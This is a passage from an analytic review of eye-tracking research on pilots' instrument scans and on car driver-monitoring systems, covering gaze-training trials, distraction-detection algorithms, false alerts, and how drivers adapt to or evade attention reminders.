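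Cormier ran a cleaner comparison with 23 novice pilots. Each made two simulated flights of about 25 minutes and watched a ten-minute training video in between. Both versions of the video had the same footage and commentary, but only one showed the expert's gaze. In level flight, the novices who had seen the gaze looked at the instruments more, as the two experts did:

| Share of looking time in level flight | Video without gaze | Video with gaze | Experts |
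|---|---|---|---|
| Windshield | 66.2% | 50.2% | 41.5% |
| Heading indicator | 9.9% | 14.1% | 14.5% |
| Airspeed indicator | 2.1% | 4.5% | 7.5% |

The novices who had seen the gaze didn't fly noticeably better, though. Cormier compared the two groups on four measures of smoothness in three phases of flight and found one significant advantage for them, in how steadily they held the wings during takeoff. If the 12 comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one such result by luck. They also rated their video as more useful and more efficient, so learners' enthusiasm is a poor guide to whether this training improves their flying.

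Both trials tested flying by hand, so neither shows whether scan training helps pilots catch failures of automation. Cormier's flights had no wind and no incidents, and smooth level flight may not require a good scan. Cormier suggests that an emergency or a slowly developing defect would better test what the novices were aware of.

The nearest evidence on failures comes from a study of air traffic controllers, mentioned by Martinez-Marquez and colleagues, in which those who fixated the relevant areas more often also detected more failures. This doesn't show that training people to look there would have the same effect, because controllers who understand the system better may both look in the right places and recognize a failure when they see one. Several of the 747 pilots looked at the label showing the wrong mode and still didn't recognize the problem.

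### Trials in other fields

There is more evidence from classrooms and laboratories. *Using eye movement modelling examples to guide visual attention* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 25 articles. Learners who saw a model's gaze looked at the relevant parts of the task sooner than other learners, by 0.83 standard deviations, and for longer, by 0.74. They also performed better, by 0.43, so the average learner who saw the gaze did better than about 67% of those who didn't. The gain in performance was a little more than half as large as the gains in attention.

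Seeing an expert's gaze improved performance on tasks without a set procedure, but not on procedural tasks. Flying a standard approach is largely procedural, while working out that something has gone wrong is less so. Gaze examples might therefore help pilots more with monitoring than they have with flying, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Some experiments measured detection or diagnosis directly. Litchfield and colleagues reported in 2010 that people identified lung nodules in chest X-rays better when they could see another person's eye movements. The eye movements helped them during the task itself, and this kind of help requires someone to have already searched the same image. A pilot facing a new failure has no such recording.

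In another experiment, 75 students watched videos in which an expert explained how to classify what they were seeing, and two of the three groups also saw the expert's gaze. Afterwards, the students classified new examples without help. Those who had seen the gaze were better at searching the new examples and interpreting what they found. This is closer to what monitoring requires, because the students had to apply what they had learned to new examples.

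In 48 of 78 experiments on showing people someone else's gaze, as in the trial with airline pilots, the comparison group differed in other ways besides not seeing the gaze, so the benefit could have come from other parts of the training. Only 23 of the experiments tested what people retained after a day or more, and pilots would need to remember what they learned for months.

### Measuring the order of looks

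Fu, Chu and colleagues (2025) write in *BEACH-Gaze* that most free software for analyzing gaze summarizes a whole recording and neglects how the scan changes over time. Their own program breaks a recording into shorter periods. Bo Fu and other colleagues then used it to study pilots making instrument landings.

*From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences* (Fu, Peña and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 36 pilots who each flew one approach to Seattle by hand, in a simulated Cessna and in poor visibility. The researchers scored how well the pilots held course, height and speed, and on that basis classed 22 approaches as successful and 14 as unsuccessful.

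During the early part of the approach, successful pilots directed 1% of their fixations outside, where there was little to see, compared with 7% for unsuccessful pilots. They also looked more at their altitude and rate of descent (23% compared with 17%). On the final descent, the two groups did not differ significantly in the share of time they spent looking at each area, but some of their scanning sequences seemed to differ. Unsuccessful pilots were 36 percentage points more likely to look from the attitude indicator to the slip indicator, which shows whether the airplane is sliding sideways, and then to the course indicator. Successful pilots were 13 points more likely to return to the attitude indicator after checking for slip. Fu and colleagues suggest that in this phase the order in which pilots look at the instruments may be more informative than whether they look at the key ones.

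The evidence that scan order matters more than dwell time is weaker than this makes it seem. Even on the final descent, pilots who directed a larger share of their fixations outside scored lower (a correlation of −0.52), and the correlation remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The groups differed in looking outside by 0.77 standard deviations, about as much as they had differed in looking at altitude earlier in the approach, when the difference was significant. So dwell shares probably mattered on the final descent too, but the comparison of 22 pilots with 14 was too small to establish it. Fu and colleagues give no significance tests for the sequences, and in a group of 14, a gap of 36 percentage points amounts to five pilots.

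It is also unclear whether the unsuccessful pilots flew badly because of their scans. A pilot who is drifting off course has good reason to keep checking the course indicator, and the analysis doesn't show whether the sequences came before or after the errors. The successful pilots also had far more experience, averaging 1,896 flight hours compared with 440 for the unsuccessful pilots.

Fu and colleagues propose a set of scores for use after simulator sessions, based on the share of time a pilot spends looking at each area and the order in which the pilot looks at them. They say nobody has yet validated these scores. They also suggest a simpler method, which is to replay a pilot's gaze alongside the airplane's path. An instructor could stop the replay when the airplane left the correct path and see what the pilot had been looking at just before. The replay would be useful even if there were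 no ideal scan.

### Does the knowledge come with the scan?

The main objection to scan training is that experts look where they do because of what they know. In *Expertise Differences in the Comprehension of Visualizations*, Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö (2011) evaluated three theories of why experts' eyes move differently: experts store and retrieve information faster, they have learned what to ignore, or they grasp more of an image at once, including what lies away from the point of gaze. In all three, the scan results from what the expert has learned. If the third is right, a replay of an expert's gaze also leaves out much of what the expert saw, because it shows only where the eyes were pointing.

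Feary, Mumaw and Billman (2020), in *Monitoring for Flight Path Management*, also told pilot trainers that people seek information to make sense of the world. An experienced pilot looks at the altimeter to answer a question, such as whether the airplane has started its descent. A learner who copies the scan may look at the same moment without a question in mind, and so not recognize that the altitude is wrong.

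Scan training might teach many experienced pilots something they can already do. *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (2014) found that pilots who used automation kept their instrument scanning skills reasonably well. Whether they kept the thinking skills needed for manual flying seemed to depend on how actively they supervised the automation.

It is also hard to say which experts trainees should copy. The most accurate pilots in the trial by Lefrançois and colleagues made shorter fixations than the others. But *Experienced pilots’ eye motions exhibit greater structure* (Hedrih, 2024) reports on a study of airline pilots in the United Kingdom in which the more experienced ones made fewer and longer fixations. Martinez-Marquez and colleagues add that commercial pilots look more at their instruments while military pilots look more out of the window, so a good scan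 evidently depends on the job.

Supporters of gaze examples can reply that learners have to look at the right thing before they can learn what it means. A novice may be looking at the wrong dial while an instructor explains a reading, and the dot shows which dial the instructor means. The experiment with 75 students supports this reply. All of them heard the same explanations, but those who also saw the gaze became better at interpreting new examples.

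Other results suggest that gaze examples do more than clarify the commentary. In a trial reported in the conference volume *ECEM 2017* (2017), 108 secondary-school students watched worked geometry problems, and those who saw the model's gaze solved later problems better. The gaze helped about equally whether the spoken explanation was ambiguous or clear, although the researchers had expected it to help more with ambiguous explanations. They also noted that in earlier studies with older learners, the gaze guided attention but didn't improve problem solving.

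People can also learn from guided looking without changing how they look afterwards. In *An eye movement pre-training fosters the comprehension of processes and functions*, learners followed a moving circle with their eyes before studying a technical system. They understood the system better than other learners did, but while studying it they looked at the relevant parts for no longer, and their eye movements were no more coherent.

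Learners' beliefs about the gaze also matter. *The Differential Impact of Gaze Cues and Their Social Information* (2026) reports two experiments in which the gaze guided learners' attention largely regardless of whose they thought it was, but learners were more motivated and learned more when they believed it was an expert's. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra effort people make when they think they are watching an expert.

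The data support the reply for beginners who get an explanation along with the gaze. They give little reason to think that copying the path is enough by itself, and even less to expect a large benefit for experienced pilots. Among the 78 experiments, about 72% of those with complete beginners found some immediate gain in learning, compared with 60% of those with learners who had some knowledge of the subject. These percentages are rough because they count any experiment with at least one positive result as finding a gain.

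*Developing a cognitive model of advanced teacher professional vision*, a paper on how teachers observe their classrooms, suggests that gaze examples mainly help people notice things, while questions and prompts make them use what they know. A flight instructor could combine the two by pausing the replay of an expert's gaze before each look at the altimeter and asking what it should read. Trainees would also need to see some failures, as in the Berlin training experiments, because a replay of a normal flight doesn't show what a failure looks like.

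### Gaze feedback during the flight

Pilots could also get feedback on their gaze while they fly. *The Neuroergonomics of Aircraft Cockpits* sets out four stages for bringing eye tracking into aviation, beginning with training on the ground and then adding gaze to flight recorder data. A computer needs a standard to assess a pilot's scan in real time. Lounis, Peysakhovich and Causse (2018), in *Intelligent cockpit*, describe a database of pilots' scans from simulator flights that can provide one.

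The same three researchers in Toulouse later built a flight eye-tracking assistant, which compares a pilot's scan with recordings from 16 airline pilots. If the scan strays too far from theirs, for example because the pilot hasn't looked at the airspeed for too long, a voice tells the pilot where to look. In a first test, five airline pilots flew an approach and landing in a simulator, and the alerts brought their eyes back to the critical instruments. The researchers also assessed the pilots' flying and their awareness of the situation, but did not measure whether the pilots caught failures of the automation.

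Other work on live feedback is at an even earlier stage. *International Conference on System-Integrated Intelligence* (2025) includes a prototype that shows a visual alert when a pilot has not looked at a critical object in time. One pilot trainer has evaluated it so far.

The Toulouse researchers concluded that their assistant should take the state of the flight into account so that it gives fewer unnecessary alerts. That makes sense for a steady airspeed, which pilots need to check less often than a changing one. But if the assistant relies on its own readings, it will also give no alert when a faulty sensor reports a normal speed, which is when the pilot most needs to compare that reading with the other instruments.

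## How does a car decide that its driver is not watching?

The Toulouse cockpit assistant compares a pilot's scan with recordings of other pilots. Cars use a simpler and cruder test of whether the driver has looked away from the road for too long. A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to infer from gaze, head position or hands whether the driver is paying attention. The European Union now requires a distraction warning in every new car (Shu, *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*, 2026).

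### From the camera to the alert

An infrared camera on the steering column, windshield pillar or central screen films the driver's face. Infrared lamps light the face without dazzling the driver, so the camera also works at night. Software finds the face in each image, then landmarks on it such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. It calculates the direction of the head from the landmarks, and the direction of gaze from the position of the pupils within the eyes. If the eyes are not clearly visible, some systems use the direction of the head instead.

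The software then works out which part of the car or the road lies in that direction. *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms* describes two ways to do this. AttenD, a Swedish algorithm, divides a 3D model of the car into zones such as the windshield, mirrors and speedometer. It counts the driver as watching the road if their gaze passes through a window and falls within a circle 90 degrees across. The other method, percent road center, counts only looks within 8 or 10 degrees of the direction the driver looks most often. A driver reading a roadside billboard or checking on a pedestrian at the curb may therefore count as watching with AttenD but not with percent road center.

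Next, a timing rule sets how much looking away triggers an alert. The first alert, or attention reminder, is usually a message or light, often with a sound. If the driver ignores it, the car may add louder sounds or vibrate the seat or steering wheel, and some cars eventually slow down and stop. Volvo's EX90, for example, starts with a sound and can stop in a safe place if the driver stays unresponsive, according to What Car?'s *Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025).

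After a driver ignores reminders, a car with partial automation may also impose a lockout, which prevents the driver from switching the automation on again for a time. *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use* (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023) cites a US survey in which 44% of people with General Motors' Super Cruise and 38% of those with Tesla's Autopilot had experienced a lockout.

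The order of these steps matters because a car that keeps steering while it slows down avoids the swerving that forced manual driving caused in the Delft experiment with the CD player.

### What steering-wheel sensors measure

Many cars with partial automation monitor the driver's hands instead of the eyes. Some have a torque sensor, which measures the turning force on the steering wheel, and others have touch sensors in the rim. Neither can detect where the driver is looking. A driver can hold the wheel with one hand and read a phone in the other.

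Torque sensors are also slow, because the software has to measure the force for a while before it can detect that the driver's hands are off the wheel. Carsten and colleagues found that the first warning typically comes 5 to 15 seconds after the driver lets go, but in some Tesla and Hyundai cars in the US it can take up to 70 seconds. Touch sensors respond faster, in less than half a second according to one manufacturer. Some drivers deliberately fool the wheel sensors, and some have fooled cameras too.

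Carmakers moved to cameras as evidence of this misuse emerged and as they began to sell systems that allow hands-free driving, according to *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025). The American Automobile Association (AAA) compared cameras with steering-wheel sensors in four popular cars on a 24-mile toll-road loop in California (*Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems*, 2022). Cameras led to faster and more persistent alerts in every type of distraction tested, regardless of lighting, according to AAA's *Face It*.

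Requiring a hand on the wheel may still be useful, since it seemed to help the supervisors in Delft respond to the fallen tree.

### One long glance or many short ones

The simplest timing rule triggers an alert when a single look away from the road exceeds a limit, commonly two or three seconds. *Improving Methods to Measure Attentiveness through Driver Monitoring* (Miller, Herbers and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of everyday driving in which glances away totaling more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. However, Carsten and colleagues consider three seconds preferable, and a supplier told them that truck drivers found a two-second limit annoying. At 60 mph, a car travels another 27 meters in that extra second.

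If any look at the road resets a single-glance timer, a driver can look away most of the time without triggering it. Cabrall and colleagues had a similar problem in the CD experiment, where some drivers looked back and forth so quickly that the software never counted enough time away to switch control. Brief glances also reset the timer before a fatal crash involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system.

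The other family of rules adds up glances over a period. AttenD uses a buffer that holds at most two seconds. The buffer drains while the driver looks away. When the driver looks back at the road, it refills after a 0.1-second delay for the eyes and mind to readjust. AttenD counts the driver as distracted when the buffer is empty.

Suppose a driver looks away for 1.8 seconds, back at the road for 0.3 seconds, and then away again. If the buffer refills as fast as it drains, the two rules give these results:

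| Time since the start | What the driver does | Two-second timer | AttenD buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Looks away | Starts at 0 s | 2.0 s left |
| 1.8 s | Looks at the road | Resets from 1.8 s to 0 | 0.2 s left |
| 1.9 s | Still looks at the road | 0 s | Starts to refill |
| 2.1 s | Looks away again | Starts again at 0 s | 0.4 s left |
| 2.5 s | Still looks away | 0.4 s | Empty |

AttenD classifies the driver as distracted 2.5 seconds after the start. The timer never triggers an alert if the driver keeps repeating this pattern, even though they look at the road only 14% of the time.

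AttenD can also miss frequent short glances away from the road. A driver who repeatedly looks away for 1.5 seconds and back for 1.6 refills the buffer completely each time, so they can spend almost half the trip looking away without an alert. Percent road center would detect this pattern. Trent Victor, who developed the measure, proposed a warning when less than 58% of a driver's fixations over one minute fell on the road center, and this driver would reach at most about 52%.

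But a one-minute average reacts slowly to a single long look away from the road. If a driver normally spends 75% of the time looking at the road center and then stops looking at it, the average takes almost 14 seconds to fall below 58%. Victor therefore combined the average with a limit on the length of single glances away. Miller and colleagues instead tried requiring the driver to look at the road for a set time before the record of looking away resets to zero.

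Drivers glance away repeatedly often enough to make these refinements worthwhile. Kircher and colleagues lent a car with AttenD to seven people, who drove it an average of 4,350 km each. When fully attentive, the drivers looked at the road center about 70% of the time. Ten seconds before the buffer ran out, that figure had fallen to about 40%, so the buffer typically ran out after a period of divided attention rather than a single look away. The algorithm triggered an average of 564 times per driver, or about once every 8 km. It gave no warning for the first ten days, and after that it vibrated the seat. The vibration had no visible effect on how quickly drivers looked back at the road, although seven drivers are too few to rule out a small effect.

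### Why cameras misjudge drivers

Miller and colleagues checked the output of infrared cameras against video from everyday driving. Human reviewers recorded where drivers were looking in more than 600,000 frames, taken from 2,082 ten-second periods. The camera systems were fairly reliable when drivers looked ahead, but less reliable at telling whether a look elsewhere was related to driving.

The researchers then examined the periods in which the cameras and the reviewers disagreed most. In 33% of them, the steering wheel probably blocked the camera's view during a turn, and in 28% the driver's arm or hand was probably in the way. In more than half of the periods with no such explanation, the driver wore glasses or sunglasses. Bright sunlight can also flood the camera, which Carsten and colleagues list among the main limitations.

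Suppliers and fleet operators told Deans and colleagues that cameras had improved greatly in the previous two or three years, including at monitoring drivers with sunglasses, facial hair or masks, but that it was still hard to make the systems work for everyone. There is no agreed industry standard for checking performance in real driving. However, the *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) from Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating program, now includes an on-road evaluation and an appendix on accessories that obstruct the camera's view.

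Head direction is a poor substitute for gaze direction when the camera cannot track the driver's eyes. AttenD's fallback counts drivers as attentive as long as their nose points roughly forward and no more than 22.5 degrees down, so it would miss someone who lowers only their eyes to look at a phone. The larger movements in rating tests are easier to detect. In one test in Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2025), the driver leans toward the passenger footwell, turns their head with the movement and looks there for up to five seconds.

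Even if the camera measures gaze perfectly, it is difficult to tell when a driver is looking at a phone held near their line of sight. A phone 60 cm from the driver's eyes and 10 cm below their view of the road is only about 9 degrees away from that view. A glance at it would count as off the road with an 8-degree circle but on the road with a 10-degree one. A phone held higher may be in exactly the same direction as the road, so gaze direction alone doesn't show which of the two the driver is looking at. Software could detect the phone itself, but in 2023 Carsten and colleagues knew of no car on sale that did this.

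Good drivers have to look away from the road to check their mirrors, so AttenD lets them look at a mirror or the speedometer for one second before its buffer starts to drain. Miller and colleagues instead weighted the time, counting three seconds on the rear-view mirror as one second of inattention and three seconds on a side mirror as two. They still found many false alarms at low speeds, when drivers look around more, and concluded that a timing rule should take speed into account.

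Designers can also suppress alerts when drivers need to look around. AttenD gives no warning below 50 km/h, or when the driver is braking, turning sharply or using a turn signal. This prevents many false alarms, but a driver reading a phone at 45 km/h in a town also gets no alert.

Whether an alert is useful also depends on what is happening on the road. *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (2024) tested algorithms on recordings of real driving in which observers had judged whether a warning was warranted. Each algorithm's score was the average of the share of warranted warnings it gave and the share of unwarranted ones it withheld, so guessing would score 0.5. AttenD scored 0.61 using gaze alone. A conventional collision warning combined with information about the driver's attention did best, at about 0.72. AttenD gave more false alarms than the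 combination, but it would have warned drivers earlier, an average of 2.8 seconds before the car's actual collision warning compared with 1.2 seconds.

### False alarms in recent cars

What Car?, a British magazine, tested six new cars in 2025 on a ten-mile loop of rural roads. On the first circuit, the driver watched the road as much as possible. On the second, the driver looked at the touchscreen, out of the side window and into their lap for up to five seconds at a time.

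| Car | False alerts on the attentive lap | Alerts on the distracted lap |
|---|---|---|
| Mazda CX-80 | 0 | After 3 s, but none for a 3 s look at the touchscreen |
| Lexus LBX | 0 | After 4 s |
| Kia EV3 | 0 | After 3 s |
| Volvo EX30 | 0 | After 3 s |
| MG HS | 2 | After 2–3 s |
| Leapmotor C10 | 3 | None for 3 s looks at the touchscreen or lap |

The MG and the Leapmotor each gave one false alert while the driver was reading a different warning on the instrument panel, and another when the driver glanced sideways before a maneuver or junction, which is good driving. The Leapmotor gave a third false alert when the driver was looking straight ahead.

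The test covered only ten miles, so a car that gave no false alerts could still average one every three or four miles, by the usual 95% standard. That is about the Leapmotor's rate. The results show that some new cars give frequent false alerts, but they are weak evidence that the other four rarely do.

Detecting distraction involves the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms. One of the machine-learning models that Miller and colleagues tested identified almost 60% of the periods in which drivers were very distracted, but it also labeled about 30% of the periods with little or no distraction as very distracted. If drivers were very distracted in 5% of periods and hardly distracted in the rest, only about one alert in ten would be correct.

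### What Subaru owners think of the alerts

The largest survey of drivers' experience with one of these systems is *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. It covered 3,475 owners of Subarus with DriverFocus, which uses an infrared camera above the central screen and works whether or not any automation is on. When DriverFocus detects distraction, the car beeps three times and displays a message to keep eyes on the road. The alerts are off while the car is in reverse or the turn signal is on.

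Among owners who used DriverFocus at least occasionally, 97% had received a distraction alert in the previous 30 days, and 28% had received ten or more. Of those with at least one alert, 43% felt that most or all of their alerts had come when they were not distracted. But only 19% said they had rarely or never been looking away from the road when alerted. Much of the disagreement between drivers and the system therefore seems to be about what counts as distraction rather than where the driver was looking.

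Owners' descriptions of these supposed false alarms support this. Some 52% said they had been changing lanes, and 37% had been adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls. The turn signal switches off the alerts, so Cox and colleagues think many of the lane changers hadn't signaled. Other alerts were probably camera errors. Among people who said they had been attentive and had rarely or never looked away, 31% had been shifting in their seat and 13% touching their face or head.

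The alerts annoyed 41% of the people who usually drove with the system on and 67% of those who used it less or never. About half of the less frequent users also thought the alerts came too soon, compared with 26% of regular users. Among the 133 people who explained why they had turned the system off in their personal settings, the main reasons were too many alerts (41%) and annoyance (40%). This fits the idea that unwanted alerts make people stop using the system, but people who already disliked it may also have been more likely to complain. Drivers who look away most will get the most alerts, so the drivers who need the system most may be the most likely to turn it off.

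Most owners tolerated the alerts. In the survey, 87% said they drove with the system on most or all of the time, and 70% wanted it in their next car. DriverFocus usually switches itself back on whenever the car starts, which partly explains the first figure. The sample may also be unusually favorable. Only 1.7% of the owners invited completed the survey, and 69% of those who did were over 60, an age group that tends to drive less distracted and would therefore get fewer alerts. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that they looked away from the road less with the system on, but the survey didn't measure where they looked.

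Cox and colleagues recommend starting with a vibration and adding sound only after repeated distraction or when the driver seems to be asleep. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) reports that drivers were less likely to find vibrating lane-departure warnings annoying than audible ones. Dealers could also show buyers what triggers an alert, which might reduce the misunderstandings but not the camera's errors.

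Euro NCAP's technical director told *What Car?* that some manufacturers had been cutting corners, and that Euro NCAP's 2026 tests would consider how drivers react to the systems on the road. McNamara (2026) reports in *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped* that the problem remained in November 2026, when Euro NCAP's Matthew Avery promised to improve driver assistance.

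### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

No camera measures whether the driver has understood the scene. AttenD's buffer refills whenever the driver's eyes point at the road, whether or not the driver takes anything in. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, nonetheless describes the buffer as representing how much information the driver has about the road.

The software may rate a daydreaming driver as fully attentive. Carsten and colleagues explain that both mind wandering and demanding mental tasks, such as a hands-free phone call, tend to make people stare straight ahead. These drivers look away less, so AttenD's buffer stays full. Victor's method is meant to detect them by counting more than 92% of fixations on the road center as a sign of mental distraction. However, Kircher and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers with no extra task exceeded 90%, so a 92% cutoff might flag many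 attentive drivers. Carmakers told a European Commission working group that their current systems couldn't detect this kind of distraction.

A car could also compare the driver's gaze with what its own sensors detect and warn a driver who hasn't looked toward a pedestrian. Subaru's system already gives its distraction alert earlier when the car detects an obstacle ahead. But drivers often fail to recognize road users they have looked at, as the left turns in Delft showed. The software also can't make the comparison if the car's sensors miss the pedestrian.

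## Do attention reminders still work after weeks of use?

Drivers can get used to an attention reminder in two ways. They may respond less as the alert becomes familiar, which psychologists call habituation. Or they may keep responding promptly but learn how inattentive they can be before the alert comes on. A carmaker that measured only response times would detect only the first problem.

### A month with Autopilot

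*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month after 90 minutes of training. Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, used the turning force on the steering wheel as a sign of attention. When it detected too little force, the central screen showed a gray icon of hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. This first stage was silent and lasted up to 15 seconds. If the driver did nothing, the icon turned red and tones began. Finally, the car slowed and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

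The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. Only 72 went beyond the first stage.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
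| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

The estimates in the first three rows account for differences between drivers, and all three changes are statistically significant. But the increase in short reminders offset the drop in long ones. Multiplying the rates by the average lengths gives about 16 minutes of reminders per 1,000 miles in week 1 and 17 minutes in week 4.

The reasons for reminders changed more than their rate did (fourth row). In week 1, most reminders went to drivers who were touching the wheel but not turning it enough for the sensor to register. By week 4, most went to drivers who had their hands off the wheel. If the video that reviewers could code is typical, these hands-off reminders rose from about 50 to about 190 per 1,000 miles.

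### Where the drivers looked

Reviewers coded video from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it. Drivers looked at the road, mirrors or windows 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. The time they spent looking at the central screen rose from 12% before the reminder to 32% during it. The reminder initially drew drivers' eyes away from the road because they had to read it on the screen.

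Around first-stage reminders, drivers spent 9 percentage points more of their time looking down or over their shoulders in week 4 than in week 1, and 8 points less looking at the screen. The share of time spent looking at the road must therefore have stayed almost the same. New owners presumably need the screen less as they learn the car, but these drivers didn't use the time saved to watch the road. The share of time they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points, and the share with both hands off the wheel rose by 33.

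The reminders hardly interrupted these activities. Drivers spent 26% of the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder on them, and 23% of the ten seconds after. When drivers let go of the wheel again after a reminder, they did so about 1.1 seconds sooner in week 4 than in week 1.

About a third of the reminders had no usable gaze data, often because it was dark or the driver wore sunglasses. Mueller and colleagues also analyzed only the periods around reminders, which at 60 mph would make up about an eighth of the driving with Autopilot on. The study therefore doesn't show whether drivers looked away more over the whole month.

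### Did drivers learn to obey or to get away with more?

Escalations became rarer and first-stage reminders got shorter, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that escalating alerts change behavior both immediately and over time. But drivers who had their hands off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on it in both week 1 and week 4, which weakens the interpretation that the reminders taught people to obey sooner. Some of the improvement may have come from drivers learning what the reminders required, since a driver who is already holding the wheel may not at first understand a message to turn it.

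The other interpretation is that drivers learned how long they could do other things before the car responded in a way that bothered them. IIHS president David Harkey argues in the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel will nudge the wheel.

Both readings fit the data, but the second explains more of it. The first doesn't explain why drivers had their hands off the wheel more and let go sooner after each reminder. The second needs refining, because drivers who had learned to predict the first reminder could have nudged the wheel just before it and received fewer reminders, but these drivers received more. They seem to have waited for the first-stage reminder before touching the wheel, since it was silent and carried no penalty. A designer could test this by adding a sound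 to the first stage or penalizing drivers who trigger it often. Mueller and colleagues similarly suggest that the car escalate faster for drivers who have recently triggered many alerts.

The study had no comparison group without reminders, so some of the changes may just reflect growing familiarity with Autopilot and the car. It also doesn't directly show how drivers adapt to a camera. Drivers ended two-thirds of the reminders by nudging the wheel, occasionally with a knee, and another 14% by turning a dial on the wheel, neither of which requires looking at the road. A camera would at least require drivers to turn their eyes or head toward the road, so they might similarly learn to glance at it briefly instead of nudging the wheel.

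Mueller and colleagues say that Autopilot did not use the car's cabin camera to monitor drivers at the time. But Automotive Fleet says Tesla began using the camera in 2021, and the study cars ran software from 2021 and 2022, so the camera may have helped monitor drivers in the later drives.

### Lockouts

Carmakers added lockouts because some drivers ignore alerts that have no consequences. *Strategies to Assist Drivers in Remaining Attentive While Under Partially Automated Driving* (Llaneras, Cannon and Green, 2017) describes an early test of such consequences, with 25 drivers in a prototype on a closed course. Drivers complied with alerts substantially more when ignoring them had consequences, but some still stayed inattentive long enough to trigger the consequences.

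In the Autopilot study, lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and one in the following weeks, mainly because drivers stopped more reminders at the first stage. Most drivers learned to do this without ever being locked out. Four of the 14 drivers caused all 16 lockouts, and one of them caused 12. Escalated reminders became rarer at nearly the same pace as lockouts, and about a quarter of them ended in a lockout in each of the first three weeks. Mueller and colleagues call the slowdown and lockout effective deterrents because lockouts fell, but that conclusion goes beyond the evidence.

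The driver with 12 lockouts got quicker at ending them. But the penalty was a weak deterrent for this driver, who incurred it 12 times in a month. It still limited the time they could spend using Autopilot inattentively. Some drivers may not have understood the penalty. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, two of them within two seconds.

In eight of the nine lockout sequences with usable video, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first reminder appeared. These drivers may have been looking elsewhere and missed the silent first stage, or thought that holding the wheel was enough.

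### The same month in a Volvo

Researchers at IIHS and MIT also lent 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 people for four weeks each. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) compared how often these people did tasks that need the eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. The car's partial automation, Pilot Assist, monitored steering force, as Autopilot did. Overhead camera footage showed what drivers were doing on highways, but the study did not measure gaze.

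Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The first update made the automatic steering more continuous. The second made the reminders more insistent, with an icon that turned red and tones that became more urgent.

| Share of time on such tasks | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
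|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Between the updates (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

The first two groups appear to have started cautiously and then relaxed, but the last column is based on very little driving. In weeks 3 and 4, the ten drivers in the second group used Pilot Assist on highways for a combined 0.6 hours, so 24.7% is about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on eating, grooming and similar tasks. One driver eating breakfast on a few trips could account for much of that. The first group's total was one hour, and the increase in these tasks as a whole was not statistically significant.

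The evidence from the third group is firmer because its drivers used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours. They spent roughly a third of that time on such tasks from the start. Weighted by hours over the whole month, only this group spent a larger share of its time on them with Pilot Assist (32%) than when driving by hand (17%). The other two groups spent a slightly smaller share, although IIHS reported in its summary that all three did these tasks more often with Pilot Assist.

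The third group was also the only one with the more insistent reminders, which evidently did not keep its drivers from multitasking. That doesn't show that the new reminders were worse than the old ones, because the group differed in two other ways. Reagan and colleagues had recruited people who drove more on highways, and the training put more emphasis on the automation's benefits. Either change could have made these drivers more relaxed about using the automation.

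### Cars that watch the eyes

AAA's road test is the most direct comparison of cameras and wheel sensors. Four researchers took their hands off the wheel and looked down, or down and to the right, until the car alerted them. Cars with cameras alerted them after 5 to 8 seconds on average, and cars with only wheel sensors took about 50 seconds longer. The Tesla, which then used only its wheel sensor, alerted them after 37 to 39 seconds every time, so an owner could easily learn the interval.

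AAA also reports that drivers were engaged about five times as much of the time in the cars with cameras. This figure reflects how often the cars gave alerts more than how attentive the drivers were, because the drivers were researchers with instructions to watch the road for five seconds after each alert.

The researchers then tried to avoid alerts by moving their eyes, heads and hands. On average, they could simulate inattention for more than five minutes at a time in the cars with wheel sensors and more than two minutes in the cars with cameras. In three of the four cars, including one with a camera, they lasted longer at night than earlier the same day. AAA attributes this to practice. If so, people who are trying to get around a camera can start learning how within hours.

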